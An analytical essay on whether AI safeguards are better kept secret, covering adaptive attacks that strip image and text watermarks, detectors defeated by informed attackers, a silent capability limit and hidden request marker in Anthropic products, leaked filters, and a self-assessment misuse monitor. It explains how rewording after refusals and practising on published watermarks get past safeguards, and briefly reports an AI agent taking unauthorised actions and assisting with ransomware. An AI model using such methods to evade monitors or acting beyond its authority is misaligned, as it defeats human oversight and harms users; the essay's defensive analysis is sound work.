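Tailoring the attack to the method made a great difference for the first three watermarks. It made almost none for Pixel Seal and Stable Signature, which generic attacks already removed, or for RoSteALS, which the detector still found after every attack, although the message inside was badly damaged. The generic attack worked far better than the tailored one against WAM. An informed attacker can also use the generic attack, so knowing the method was no disadvantage there, but it helped little.

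Even a large difference between informed and uninformed attackers does not mean that secrecy would have protected the watermark, because an attacker may be able to identify it from the pictures. The classifier recognised every StegaStamp picture in the second collection, so keeping the choice of watermark secret would not have hindered an attacker who had the classifier. It identified only 73% of Tree-Ring pictures and mistook 62 of them for unmarked pictures, so the attacker left those watermarks alone. It recognised just 63% of ZoDiac pictures, but it usually mistook the others for Tree-Ring, and the same attack suited both watermarks.

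The classifier was trained on examples of all eight methods, so, like the fingerprinting tests that work from a list of known designs, it could not have identified a private one. Bulychev and colleagues also limited the strength of most of the generic attacks so that they damaged images no more than their own did. An attacker who cared less about image quality could have used stronger generic attacks, so part of the benefit of knowing the method is a better-looking picture.

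### Practising on the wrong text watermark

*Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models* (Diaa, Aremu and Lukas, 2024) tested an attacker who prepares for one text watermark but meets another. The researchers trained small open language models to reword text so that the developer's detector would no longer find the watermark. The attacker knew how a watermark worked but did not have the developer's key, detector or watermarked text. Training took less than seven hours on one graphics processor and cost under $10.

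In one experiment, researchers trained models against each of four published watermarks, including one of the Red-Green type, and then tested each model on all four. At least 96.6% of texts escaped detection when the model had trained on the watermark it faced, and at least 94.3% did when it had trained on a different one. These figures are the lowest in each group rather than averages, but they suggest that preparing for the wrong watermark lowers an attacker's success rate by only about two percentage points. Training on all four watermarks at once worked no better than training on the best single one.

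Having no practice at all cost much more. In a test of one watermark on a larger model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, Diaa and colleagues compared several attackers:

| Attacker's rewording model | Texts that escaped detection |
|---|---|
| **Small model, no practice** | 61.8% |
| **ChatGPT 3.5, no practice** | 86.1% |
| **Small model, practised on another watermark** | 90.9–97.6% |
| **Different small model, practised on the right watermark** | 97.3% |

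Practising on a watermark improved the small model's result by about 30 points or more, and knowing which watermark the developer used seems to have added very little. A developer that keeps its choice secret still can't stop attackers from practising on methods others have published.

Diaa and colleagues suggest that the skill carries over because all four watermarks work on individual words or parts of words, so whatever disrupts one tends to disrupt the others. They got consistent results with three newer watermarks, including SynthID's. The skill might not carry over to a private watermark that works differently, and the experiment cannot show whether it would. The experiment also used only book reports, stories and fake news, with language models judging the quality. Computer code and short factual answers are harder to reword freely, so an attacker might need to know more about the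 watermark there.

### Detectors that failed once attackers knew about them

The largest gap between informed and uninformed attackers comes from an older study, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017). It examined ten detectors that other researchers had designed to spot slightly altered pictures of the kind used in transfer attacks. The study considered three attackers. The first did not know there was a detector. The second knew the detector's type and how its owner had trained it, but did not have the trained detector itself. The third knew everything, including the weights.

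One of the detectors, from Grosse and colleagues, caught 98.5% of the attempts by the attacker who was unaware of it, in a test on pictures of handwritten digits. The classifier still read half of the pictures that the detector missed correctly, so fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded. The attacker who knew everything succeeded every time, and had to change the pictures only about 10% more than if there had been no detector.

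On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, the detector performed poorly even when the attacker was unaware of it, so keeping it secret could not have made it effective. To catch 70% of the altered images, it also had to flag 40% of the unaltered ones.

Six of the ten detectors were significantly less effective than their designers had believed, even against an attacker who was not trying to avoid them. None withstood the attacker with full knowledge. Five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

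The digit experiment overstates the risk to a developer of publishing a design, because the most knowledgeable attacker also had the weights. The middle attacker is a closer match, since a published design reveals how a detector works but not its weights. Carlini and Wagner report that attacks without the weights could also succeed if the attacker trained a similar detector and prepared the pictures against it.

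*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) re-evaluates newer language-model defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, and reports that stronger attacks adapted to these defences get past them.

### When the mechanism matters

If uninformed attackers succeed at rate *U*, knowing the mechanism can raise their success rate by at most 1 − *U*. Against the text watermarks, attackers who had practised on the wrong one already succeeded at least 94.3% of the time, so knowing which one was deployed could add at most 5.7 percentage points. Against Tree-Ring, the best generic attack succeeded only about 7% of the time, so knowing the mechanism could add up to about 93 points.

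RoSteALS shows, however, that knowing the safeguard does not always help an attacker, even when the generic attack leaves room for improvement. The safeguard must also have a weakness that a generic attack misses and an attack tailored to it can exploit. The digit detector is the extreme case, since it stopped nearly all attackers who were unaware of it but none who fully understood it.

A large benefit from secrecy is therefore a doubtful advantage, because the safeguards that gain the most from it also lose the most if the secret gets out. A developer can measure this benefit before release by giving one group of testers a full description of the safeguard, giving another group none, and having both attack it. None of these studies did that for a classifier that screens requests to a chatbot, although the digit detector is similar, since it is also a trained model that judges whether an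 input is hostile.

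## Secret safeguards that came to light

Developers rarely arrange experiments that compare informed and uninformed attackers on safeguards already in use. However, a few deployed safeguards have lost their secrecy. From these cases we can learn how the secret came out, how long it lasted and what followed, but not how the same safeguard would have fared if its developer had published it from the start.

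### The silent limits on Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model at the time. In the launch announcement, the company described new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs). If a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer instead, and the user would get a notice.

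Anthropic described a fourth safeguard only in the system card, the 319-page safety document published with the model. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay published the next day, reproduces the original passage. Anthropic wanted to make Fable less useful for "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. Its examples of such work were pipelines for a model's initial training, systems for training across many machines, and the design of AI chips. Unlike the other three safeguards, this one "will not be visible to the user". Fable would still answer, but less well. Anthropic listed three ways to do this: changing the prompt, using steering vectors (adjustments to the model's internal activity while it runs), and giving the model extra training that alters few of its weights. It expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic,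 concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Anthropic disclosed that the safeguard existed, what it was for and roughly how it worked, but hid the safeguard's decision on each request. A shop does something similar when it posts a sign that says plain-clothes detectives are on duty but doesn't identify them.

The company gave two reasons for having the restriction. First, it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. Second, its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and a technical limit would work even on people who ignored the terms.

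Burying the policy in a long document hid it for a few hours at most. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, credits Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to the passage. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the backlash began within hours of the release and came from AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic as well as from its regular critics. Anthropic backed down on Wednesday, the day after the release. A spokesperson said "We made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

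Flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, like those in the other three areas. Developers using Claude's API would get a refusal with a reason. By 11 June, Anthropic had rewritten the passage and noted this in the changelog of its *System Card* (2026). The next day it suspended Fable to comply with US export controls, and it restored access on 1 July, according to a notice that Willison (2026) quoted in August. The silent version therefore probably ran for no more than three days.

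That is too short to show whether the safeguard worked. No report of the episode describes anyone getting around it, and Anthropic replaced it because of the reaction, not because anyone had defeated it.

### Why Anthropic chose silence

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes a statement from Anthropic's ClaudeDevs account that explains the company's reasoning. According to the statement, a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, and making it robust takes time. Anthropic could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it quickly "with very few false positives".

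If people can see when a classifier flags them, they can reword a forbidden request until it gets through. A developer who expects this has to flag a margin of requests around the forbidden ones, and some requests in that margin are harmless. The bank in Ghalme and colleagues' model left a similar margin without rejecting good applicants, because they raised their scores to clear it. People with harmless requests mostly don't reword them, so a chatbot's margin produces false positives. If people can't see when they're flagged, the developer can leave the margin out.

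Later events are consistent with this argument. When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it warned that users might see more false positives. In the revised system card, it says it prioritized the robustness and coverage of its classifiers to launch sooner, and would work on their precision afterwards. It had taken the same approach with the safeguards that were already visible. In the launch announcement, Anthropic admitted that these were stricter than ideal and would sometimes catch harmless requests. *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* explains that starting with a very broad biology classifier let Anthropic release the model while research on a narrower one continued.

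Anthropic said in its launch announcement that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback, so a visible classifier triggered one in fewer than 5%. The silent safeguard was expected to affect 0.03% of traffic. These figures measure different things, and much of the gap may reflect how few people build frontier models. Anthropic has not published the frontier-development safeguard's false-positive rates from before and after the change, which would test its claim.

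*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* makes the related argument that silence helps because automated attacks often learn from each refusal but would learn little from an answer that is only a bit worse. But it also asks in a footnote why, if silence makes a safeguard harder to beat, Anthropic did not use it against cyberattacks and biological weapons, where misuse seems more dangerous.

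By its own account, Anthropic had spent months strengthening the visible safeguards and considered them robust enough for a general release. The frontier-development safeguard was apparently not ready for people to probe. If so, Anthropic kept quiet about it because there had not been time to make it robust, and accepted an unpopular design to avoid delaying the release. Film studios similarly relied on obscurity to gain time with DVDs.

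The company reports in the system card that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and signs of what it calls apparent distress in the model. The version it launched did not increase those signs. Visible struggling could also expose a secret restriction, so a developer who wants to hide one has to weaken the model's answers without making it visibly struggle.

### What the silence cost

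Much of the anger was about the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Making the safeguard visible does not address either objection. Willison wrote that he would rather Anthropic dropped this category of refusals.

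The most practical objection to silence is that users cannot report false positives they cannot see. A user who gets a visible refusal for a harmless request can complain, and *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* credits such complaints with making Anthropic's earlier classifiers more precise. With a silent safeguard, Anthropic would have had to find these mistakes itself. Outsiders also could not have checked the 0.03% figure or noticed if the safeguard had gradually spread to other kinds of work.

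Researchers also could not trust their results. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a safety researcher works close to the forbidden area and that the safeguard weakens 1% of her answers. Fable gives a poor answer 10% of the time on its own and 60% of the time when weakened. If she gets a poor answer, the chance that the safeguard caused it is

(0.01 × 0.6) / (0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 5.7%.

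She would nearly always be wrong to blame the safeguard, but she could never rule it out. A notice would settle the matter. According to the essay, almost none of the safety researchers its author asked could tell whether their work would trigger the limits, and they were very hesitant to use Fable as a result. So a safeguard meant to affect fewer than one organisation in a thousand influenced the behaviour of people whose work it may never have limited.

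A visible safeguard makes a model's benchmark score easier to explain. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scored 84.3%, while Mythos 5, which has the same weights but fewer safeguards, scored 88.0%. Anthropic can explain the difference because it counted the attempts in which a safety refusal handed the task to Opus 4.8 (20.9% of them). An outside tester facing silent limits would have seen only a lower score.

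A commenter under the essay described encountering the visible version. Fable had switched to Opus 4.8 while he was checking possibly faulty mathematics in a machine learning paper. He said the answers were good and that he would not have known about the switch without the notice. This looks like a false positive of the kind Anthropic had warned about, but he could see and report it.

Other commenters disagreed about whether secrecy would have fooled its targets. One called it security by obscurity and predicted that China would learn to recognise the weakened answers within a few hours. Another doubted this, because someone who has never seen Fable's full ability at AI research has nothing to compare a weakened answer with. Outsiders have the same difficulty with watermarks when they lack an unmarked copy of the model. Neither commenter had any evidence, and the safeguard did not run long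 enough to produce any.

*After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it wanted, for example, to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips. A state-backed laboratory has the resources to compare many answers from many models, but a doctoral student usually does not. If the first commenter was right, the silence would have misled mainly such students rather than the adversaries Anthropic wanted to stop.

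Distrust continued after the policy ended. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, wrote that he could not trust the best model in the world to work in his own field. After the reversal, he praised Anthropic for changing course quickly but said this did not fully repair the broken trust. Some users were already suspicious. Goldman recalls that earlier in the year developers had complained about unannounced changes that they said had made Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, worse.

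### The marker in Claude Code

Anthropic's next secret to come out was also in Claude Code, and it was revealed on 30 June 2026, three weeks after Fable's release. Claude Code runs on the programmer's own computer and sends requests to a Claude model. Each request includes a system prompt, a set of background instructions that users do not normally read, and one sentence in it gives the date. *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (2026), by a developer who writes under the name Thereallo, showed that the program sometimes altered the punctuation of this sentence to pass on information about the user.

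The program changed nothing for most people, because their requests went straight to Anthropic. It acted only if the user had redirected requests through another address. Resellers of Claude access do this, but so do companies with an internal gateway and some researchers. The program then checked whether the computer was set to a Chinese time zone, whether the address was on a list of domains, and whether the address contained the name of a Chinese AI company. Yang Liang (2026) reports in *Anthropic 回应 Claude Code 暗藏代码检测中国用户*, a Chinese news report, that the list had 147 entries, including large Chinese companies and many services that pass on requests to Claude.

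The sentence encoded three yes-or-no answers through its choice among four nearly identical apostrophes and its use of hyphens or slashes in the date. Together, these choices allow eight combinations, exactly enough for three such answers. A person reading the sentence would see an ordinary date, but Anthropic's servers could presumably decode the answers.

This was steganography in the sense of the prisoners' problem, with the user as the warden. The program stored its lists in scrambled form, but the key to unscramble them gave no real protection. It was a single byte, which has only 256 possible values, and nobody needed to try them because the key was also in the program.

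Even so, the secret lasted about three months. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, said that Anthropic had launched the marker as an experiment in March. A Reddit user who had also taken the program apart traced it to the 2 April version, according to Yang Liang. Two days before that version came out, Anthropic accidentally leaked roughly 512,000 lines of code, and developers were searching it within hours, according to Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*. They found other surprises, such as code that appears to scan prompts for signs of frustration. If the Reddit user's date is right, the marker was added too late to appear in the leaked code.

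The marker probably also stayed secret as long as it did because it never blocked a request. A reseller whose requests carried it would have noticed nothing unusual, like a burglar walking past Swire's hidden camera. Thereallo found the marker while examining the program for privacy reasons, since the program can read a programmer's files and run commands. Thereallo shows no sign of having wanted to evade anything.

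Anthropic said the marker was meant to prevent account abuse by unauthorised resellers and to protect against distillation. ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Prohibits Employees from Using Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026) reports that Shihipar added that the team had since introduced stronger measures and had been planning to remove the marker for a while. Yang Liang dated the version without it to 2 July. Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) suggests that the export controls of 12 June may have prompted the marker, but that cannot be right if the marker was already running in the spring.

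It is unclear whether the marker did any good. In a letter that Reuters saw, Anthropic accused the Chinese technology company Alibaba of a distillation campaign that ran from 22 April to 5 June and involved more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude (Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, all while the marker was in use. If the campaign happened as Anthropic describes, the marker evidently did not prevent it. The marker may have helped Anthropic trace the campaign, but the company has not said so, and the exchanges may not have come through Claude Code.

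Exposure ended the marker's usefulness. Thereallo judged that any serious adversary could defeat the signal, and that it would mostly catch ordinary developers with unusual but legitimate set-ups. The marker fits MITRE's definition of a mechanism that relies on obscurity, because knowing how it works is enough to defeat it. Shihipar's remark about stronger measures suggests that Anthropic no longer depended on the marker.

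Thereallo argued that Anthropic could have collected the same information openly, in a documented field, and that hiding it "makes every other privacy claim harder to believe". An open field would have reassured honest users, but from the first day it would also have shown resellers what to change, so secrecy probably had some value for this mechanism while it lasted. Whether it was justified overall depends on whether three months of information about careless resellers outweighed the later damage to trust, and only Anthropic knows how useful that information was.

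Alibaba classed Claude Code as high-risk software and banned it at work from 10 July, telling employees to use its own tool, Qoder. *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns* (Shen, 2026) and AsiaOne's *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (2026) both connect the decision to the hidden code. Anthropic already prohibited Chinese companies from using its models, so on paper Alibaba was not a customer it wanted. The ban may matter less than Malwarebytes' advice to other worried developers, which was to inspect what their AI tools send, review updates before installing them, and not depend on a single assistant. Malwarebytes also noted that a week after the discovery, Anthropic had still not published a detailed account of what had happened.

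### Three older cases

Developers had already learned that it is hard to keep anything secret in software on a user's machine. When GitHub released a preview of Copilot, its programming assistant, in June 2021, the extension installed on users' machines included a filter with about 1,170 blocked words. GitHub had stored the words as hashes, short codes that cannot be directly converted back into words. But anyone can compute the code for a word they suspect and check whether it is on the list, and ordinary vocabulary is small enough to guess. By early September, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, had recovered most of the list.

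Many entries were slurs, but the list also included "Israel" and "Palestine". Another entry blocked a famous piece of video game code that Copilot had been caught reproducing. Once the list was exposed, the filter was easy to avoid, but this mattered little for a filter on rude words in a programming tool. Outsiders could also see false positives that GitHub had not explained to anyone, so in this case the secrecy had mainly protected the company from questions about its choices.

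On 5 August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos bound for its iCloud storage with fingerprints of known images of child sexual abuse. It published a technical summary but not NeuralHash, the trained network that computed the fingerprints. Less than two weeks later, a developer announced that they had found the network in an already released version of the iPhone's software and rebuilt it. Within a day, others had produced a collision, a pair of different pictures with the same fingerprint. An attacker could use collisions to get innocent pictures flagged.

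Apple replied that this was not the final version, and that a second check on its servers would catch such false matches. It kept the design of that check private, which was easier to do on its own servers than on users' devices, where the network had already been extracted. Apple postponed the system in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022, so it was never tested in practice. Most of the opposition concerned privacy and the fear that governments would demand other uses, so the extracted network was at most one of several reasons for dropping the system.

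Stable Diffusion, an image generator, was released to the public in August 2022 with a safety filter. The filter's code was public, but it stored the forbidden concepts only as lists of numbers, and no documentation explained what the numbers represented. About six weeks after the release, *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) showed that the filter looked for 17 concepts, all of them sexual, and ignored violence and gore.

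Users who ran the program themselves could switch the filter off anyway, so knowing the concepts added little to what a determined person could do. The missing documentation misled those who relied on the filter, for example to build a product on top of the model. They had no way of knowing that it did not block violent pictures. Rando and colleagues recommended that developers document such filters properly, so that others could find the gaps and help close them.

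### A disputed claim about SynthID

Sometimes an outsider claims to have uncovered a secret safeguard and its owner disputes the claim. In April 2026, a developer published software on GitHub and claimed to have used about 200 images from Gemini to reverse-engineer the watermark that Google's SynthID puts in pictures. The developer said the work showed how to remove the watermark or add it to other pictures. Google told The Verge that it was wrong to say the tool could systematically remove SynthID watermarks.

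The two positions are partly compatible, because a person can find traces of a watermark, and even weaken it in some pictures, without being able to remove it reliably. A claim of "reverse engineering" can mean reading the mark, forging it or removing it, which are separate achievements. Google lets people check pictures in Gemini, so outsiders can test claims about removal against the real detector. Until someone publishes such a test with many pictures, the episode is weak evidence that SynthID's image watermark has lost its secrecy.

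### The secrets that nobody found

Leaving out the SynthID dispute, the cases look like this:

| Safeguard | Where it ran | How outsiders learned of it | Time until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fable 5's silent limits** | Anthropic's servers | Anthropic disclosed the policy | None |
| **Claude Code marker** | User's computer | A developer took the program apart | About 3 months |
| **Copilot word list** | User's computer | A researcher decoded it | About 2 months |
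| **NeuralHash network** | User's phone | A developer extracted it | 13 days after Apple's announcement |
| **Stable Diffusion filter** | User's computer | Researchers decoded it | About 6 weeks |

The table includes only safeguards whose secrets came out, so it does not show that secret safeguards last three months at best. Suppose that developers introduce 100 secret safeguards on the same day and that outsiders expose ten of them within a year, after three months on average. A list of known cases made at the end of that year would contain ten secrets with an average life of three months, although the other 90 lasted the whole year. Estimating *p*, the share of attackers who identify a hidden mechanism, would require the number of safeguards that stayed secret, which the list does not include.

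In all four cases in the table where outsiders uncovered the secret themselves, they had the software on their own machines. The only safeguard that ran on a company's servers became known because the company described it. These cases support the old warning about reverse engineering and give developers good reason to expect that outsiders will uncover the secrets in any software they ship to users. They provide very little evidence about classifiers that stay on the developer's servers, where most chatbot safeguards run.

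A missing entry also doesn't mean that a secret is safe. The people in these cases published what they found, usually because they cared about privacy or research. A reseller who discovered the Claude Code marker in May would have had good reason to adjust quietly and keep using Claude, like the silent attacker CERIAS warned about. For at least some of those three months, the people the marker was meant to detect may have known about it while everyone else did not.

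## Hiding the verdict instead of the design

A developer can publish how a safeguard works without revealing what it decided about a particular conversation. Anthropic did this briefly with Fable 5's silent limits, and has done it on a much larger scale with a system that records suspicious conversations without changing Claude's answers.

### What a refusal tells an attacker

Many chatbot safeguards let users see their verdicts. Claude, for example, can end a conversation it judges harmful. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Gives Claude Power to End Harmful Conversations*, the user then can't send new messages in that thread but can edit an earlier one and try again. Anthropic introduced the feature mainly for the model's possible welfare, so this is not a design flaw. But a user who rewords a request after each refusal learns something about where the limit is, even without knowing what kind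 of mechanism enforces it.

Suppose that a safeguard catches 95% of harmful requests and that attempts are independent. If it blocks them visibly, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts gets through is

1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup> ≈ 92%,

and the attacker knows which one it was. If the same safeguard only records its verdicts, the 50 attempts leave 47 or 48 flags on the attacker's account. Repetition helps the attacker in the first case and the developer in the second. The attacker does get all 50 answers in the second case, unless something else stops them.

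In practice, people improve when they can see which attempts failed, so visible blocks probably work less well than calculated. Silent flags may also work less well, because a wording that escapes detection once will probably escape it again.

In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated attack on AI safeguards. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, by Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, reports that the attack evades the strongest safeguards companies have deployed. Determined people also attack safeguards by hand. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes sophisticated attackers who continuously test the company's safeguards.

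### Claude's assessment of its own conversations

Anthropic's self-assessment system adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*). Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. Claude also explains its assessment in one sentence.

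The user sees none of this. The exchange also stays out of the rest of the conversation, according to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude therefore has no record of its verdict when it writes its next answer, so a user presumably cannot learn the verdict by asking.

A second report, 凤凰网's *难怪Claude突然封号！Anthropic自曝：你聊的每句话，它都在后台悄悄举报* (2026), retells one of Anthropic's examples. A user who claimed to be running a company security exercise asked for a program to encrypt a folder, then for changes that turned it into ransomware. Claude complied, but in its hidden assessment it named the violation, recorded that it had not refused, and gave the conversation the highest priority, 10. In another example, Claude refused but still filed an assessment with a priority of 5.

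A language model can assess every response with little extra computation because it keeps its intermediate calculations in memory while it writes and doesn't have to process the conversation again. 凤凰网 puts the extra computation at less than 2%, whereas some separate safety models that reprocess the whole conversation use almost a quarter of a system's computing power.

On Fable 5, self-assessment flags 78% of potentially harmful conversations and 94% of high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Zhang and colleagues measured these rates against the verdicts of a stronger classifier, a model working from written instructions. The figures therefore measure how often self-assessment agrees with that classifier, and a harmful conversation that both overlook does not count as a miss.

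Larger models caught more violations. In a comparison of four sizes at the same false-positive rate, the smallest caught about 16%, the next two 44% and 53%, and the largest 96%, according to 凤凰网.

Anthropic has used the system since June 2026. Every night it groups the day's flags by organisation and sends the worst cases to human investigators. According to the same report, more than half of the organisations it identified this way had triggered no other safeguard in the previous month, and about a third of the flags fell outside existing rules.

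One investigation found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse by a single customer, and Anthropic passed the evidence to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September the system exposed a group using Claude Code to automate romance scams. It also recorded cases in which Claude, working as an agent, took actions its user had not authorised.

### Why Anthropic does not use it to block

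Anthropic also tested self-assessment as a real-time block. Both Chinese reports say that blocking lowered attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. One says the test used 24 tasks, which would mean 19 successes without blocking and 13 with it. According to the reports, Anthropic explained that attackers could reword each blocked message until one got through.

When the system only recorded its verdicts, it flagged 21 of 24 test runs. If the runs with blocking used the same tasks, and each flag had permanently ended its run, at most three attackers (12.5%) could have succeeded. With blocking, 13 succeeded. The difference is a rough estimate of how many attackers succeeded by trying again, although some may have succeeded before the system flagged them.

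With so few tasks, chance could account for part of the drop from 19 to 13. The test also compared a visible block with no block, so it did not measure how much a hidden verdict protects. In the runs where the system stayed silent, it did not reduce the attackers' immediate success, but its silence helped Anthropic find them afterwards.

### Compared with a secret design

A single public post can reveal a safeguard's design to everyone, but the safeguard produces a new verdict for each conversation. An attacker who learns that Anthropic flagged one conversation still knows little about whether it will flag a different one. In this respect a verdict is more like a key than a design, because losing one does limited damage. A leak of the model's weights would remove that advantage by exposing every verdict at once.

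Anthropic evidently thinks it can safely publish this design. It has described how self-assessment works, how it trained Claude to do it, and how often it fails. Some of this would help an attacker very little. In one experiment, Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, and 凤凰网 reports that detection of the missing category hardly fell. For fraud, it remained at 80% to 90% or more. Knowing which harms Claude was trained on would therefore not have shown an attacker which harms the system would miss.

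The system's successes in actual use are weaker evidence for publishing the design, because they date from June to October, before Anthropic announced the system. The people it caught knew neither its verdicts nor its mechanism. They could have expected some kind of monitoring, since Anthropic had already listed offline monitoring alongside real-time classifiers in its report on the ASL-3 safeguards, a set of protections for its more capable models. But they didn't know that Claude reviews every answer it gives.

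If the number of flagged organisations falls now that the system is public, it could mean either that attackers have found ways to avoid suspicion or that they have moved to open models that nobody monitors. The second would count as a success for Anthropic but not necessarily for anyone else. Figures from before and after the announcement would help, and Anthropic has the data to produce them.

None of the experiments on informed and uninformed attackers compared hiding the verdict with hiding the design on the same safeguard. The case for preferring verdict secrecy therefore rests on the mechanism and one small test. It is still fairly good, at least against attackers who need many attempts. An attacker who succeeds on the first attempt and can use the answer immediately loses little by not knowing the verdict.

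### Harm that has already happened

A silent flag lets the answer through. The customer in the child abuse case had committed more than 100,000 violations by the time Anthropic counted them. Claude may have refused some of those requests, but visibly blocking every flagged one would have given the customer less of what they wanted. The operations in Anthropic's September misuse report had also started before the company disrupted them.

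How much a delayed response matters depends on the kind of harm. A romance scam takes weeks of messages to many victims, so catching the scammers after a day prevents most of the damage. But if a single answer contains what somebody needs to make a biological weapon, a review that night is too late. This is a good reason to visibly block the most dangerous requests, even though visible blocks encourage people to probe them. A developer can also silently record who repeatedly triggers these blocks.

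Unlike Fable 5's silent limits, self-assessment leaves the answer as it was. What it costs honest users is privacy and the chance to object.

### Flags that users cannot contest

A false-positive rate of 1% still affects many innocent people when the number of conversations is enormous, as one critic quoted by 凤凰网 pointed out. Reviewing flags in batches reduces the problem. If someone has 20 harmless conversations in a day, each with an independent 1% chance of being flagged, the chance of at least one flag is about 18%, but the chance of three or more is only about 0.1%. An investigator who looks only at accounts with repeated flags will therefore leave most of these people alone. Real-time blocking doesn't allow this because it has to act on each flag immediately.

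The calculation fails for people whose ordinary work looks suspicious. If the system wrongly flags a security researcher once, it will probably do so again for the same reason. Anthropic can add an exception to the assessment instruction, for example that a customer is legitimately looking for flaws in a particular program. But somebody has to know the exception is needed, and a hidden verdict gives them no sign that it is.

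People can object to a flag only when it has consequences. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) describes an appeals process for accounts that Anthropic has flagged but not banned. From 8 July, the process could require a selfie and a scan of a passport or driving licence. This gives wrongly suspected users a way to respond, but they may have to give Anthropic more personal information.

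Some consequences go beyond the user's account. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two cases in which Anthropic reported users to the police within six weeks. In August, a man told Claude that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. He later said he had been joking, and as of early September the police had not arrested him. The other user, a woman in Florida, threatened to attack a sheriff's office. Deputies arrested her, and she told investigators that she used Claude as a diary.

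Brinsa objects that Anthropic has not published who decides how to respond to such threats, how quickly, or at what threshold. He does not argue that the company should have ignored either threat. In the Florida case, automated monitoring flagged the messages and people then read them. Whether or not that monitoring was self-assessment, a developer could publish its threshold for calling the police without revealing what it had decided about any particular user. Some dangerous people might stay just below a published threshold, but everyone else would know what to expect.

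### What a ban gives away

A developer that acts on its verdicts cannot hide them forever. When it bans an account, the owner learns that something was flagged. If the owner had sent 500 requests, a safeguard that showed its verdicts would have revealed 500 of them, while the ban reveals only one, without identifying the request that caused it. Waiting until the end of the day to ban the account makes the cause harder to guess.

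A group that loses many accounts can still learn something from that single verdict by comparing the accounts, although each comparison requires losing another one. Bans also make innocent customers look for explanations. For months, developers wondered why accounts that worked one evening were gone the next morning. 凤凰网 attributes these bans to self-assessment but gives no evidence that the system caused any particular ban.

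Developers may also share verdicts with a customer. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reports on a product for organisations whose conversations Anthropic does not keep. The product, which entered public beta in November, helps them spot misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in their own cloud storage. This suits a company worried about a stolen password or a dishonest employee, since the thief or employee presumably would not see the flags. It would do less against an organisation that is itself misusing Claude.

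### Known triggers in other people's hands

People can also learn from visible refusals how to trigger a safeguard on purpose. An October 2026 report described a website script that somebody had filled with alarming phrases, apparently to make AI tools refuse to analyse it. Whoever wrote it did not need to know how any classifier worked, because anyone who uses a chatbot can learn what kind of language makes it refuse.

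Such a trick harms the person who asks an AI tool whether the script is safe. A safeguard that only recorded its verdict would have let the tool finish its analysis, but it might also have flagged that person, who would not have known why.

### Watermark detectors

A watermark detector returns a verdict on every file submitted to it. If the detector is public, people trying to remove a watermark can use it to check whether they have succeeded. The BOWS entrants used their detector this way.

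Withholding the verdict can work for a misuse flag, but not for a detector of marked AI pictures, because the marks are there so that other people can recognise those pictures. The developer can only choose who gets a verdict, how detailed it is and how often they may ask for one.

Google was cautious at first about who could use its SynthID detector, but opened it to the general public after about half a year. In May 2025 it announced a website that checked files for the watermark and highlighted the parts most likely to carry it. Early testers got access first, and journalists, media professionals and researchers could join a waiting list. In November 2025 Google let anyone check a picture in the Gemini app, and it added videos the following month.

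Opening the detector to the public made SynthID much more useful to people who aren't journalists and receive a doubtful picture. It also let anyone trying to remove the watermark, including the developer who claimed in April 2026 to have reverse-engineered it, test whether they had succeeded.

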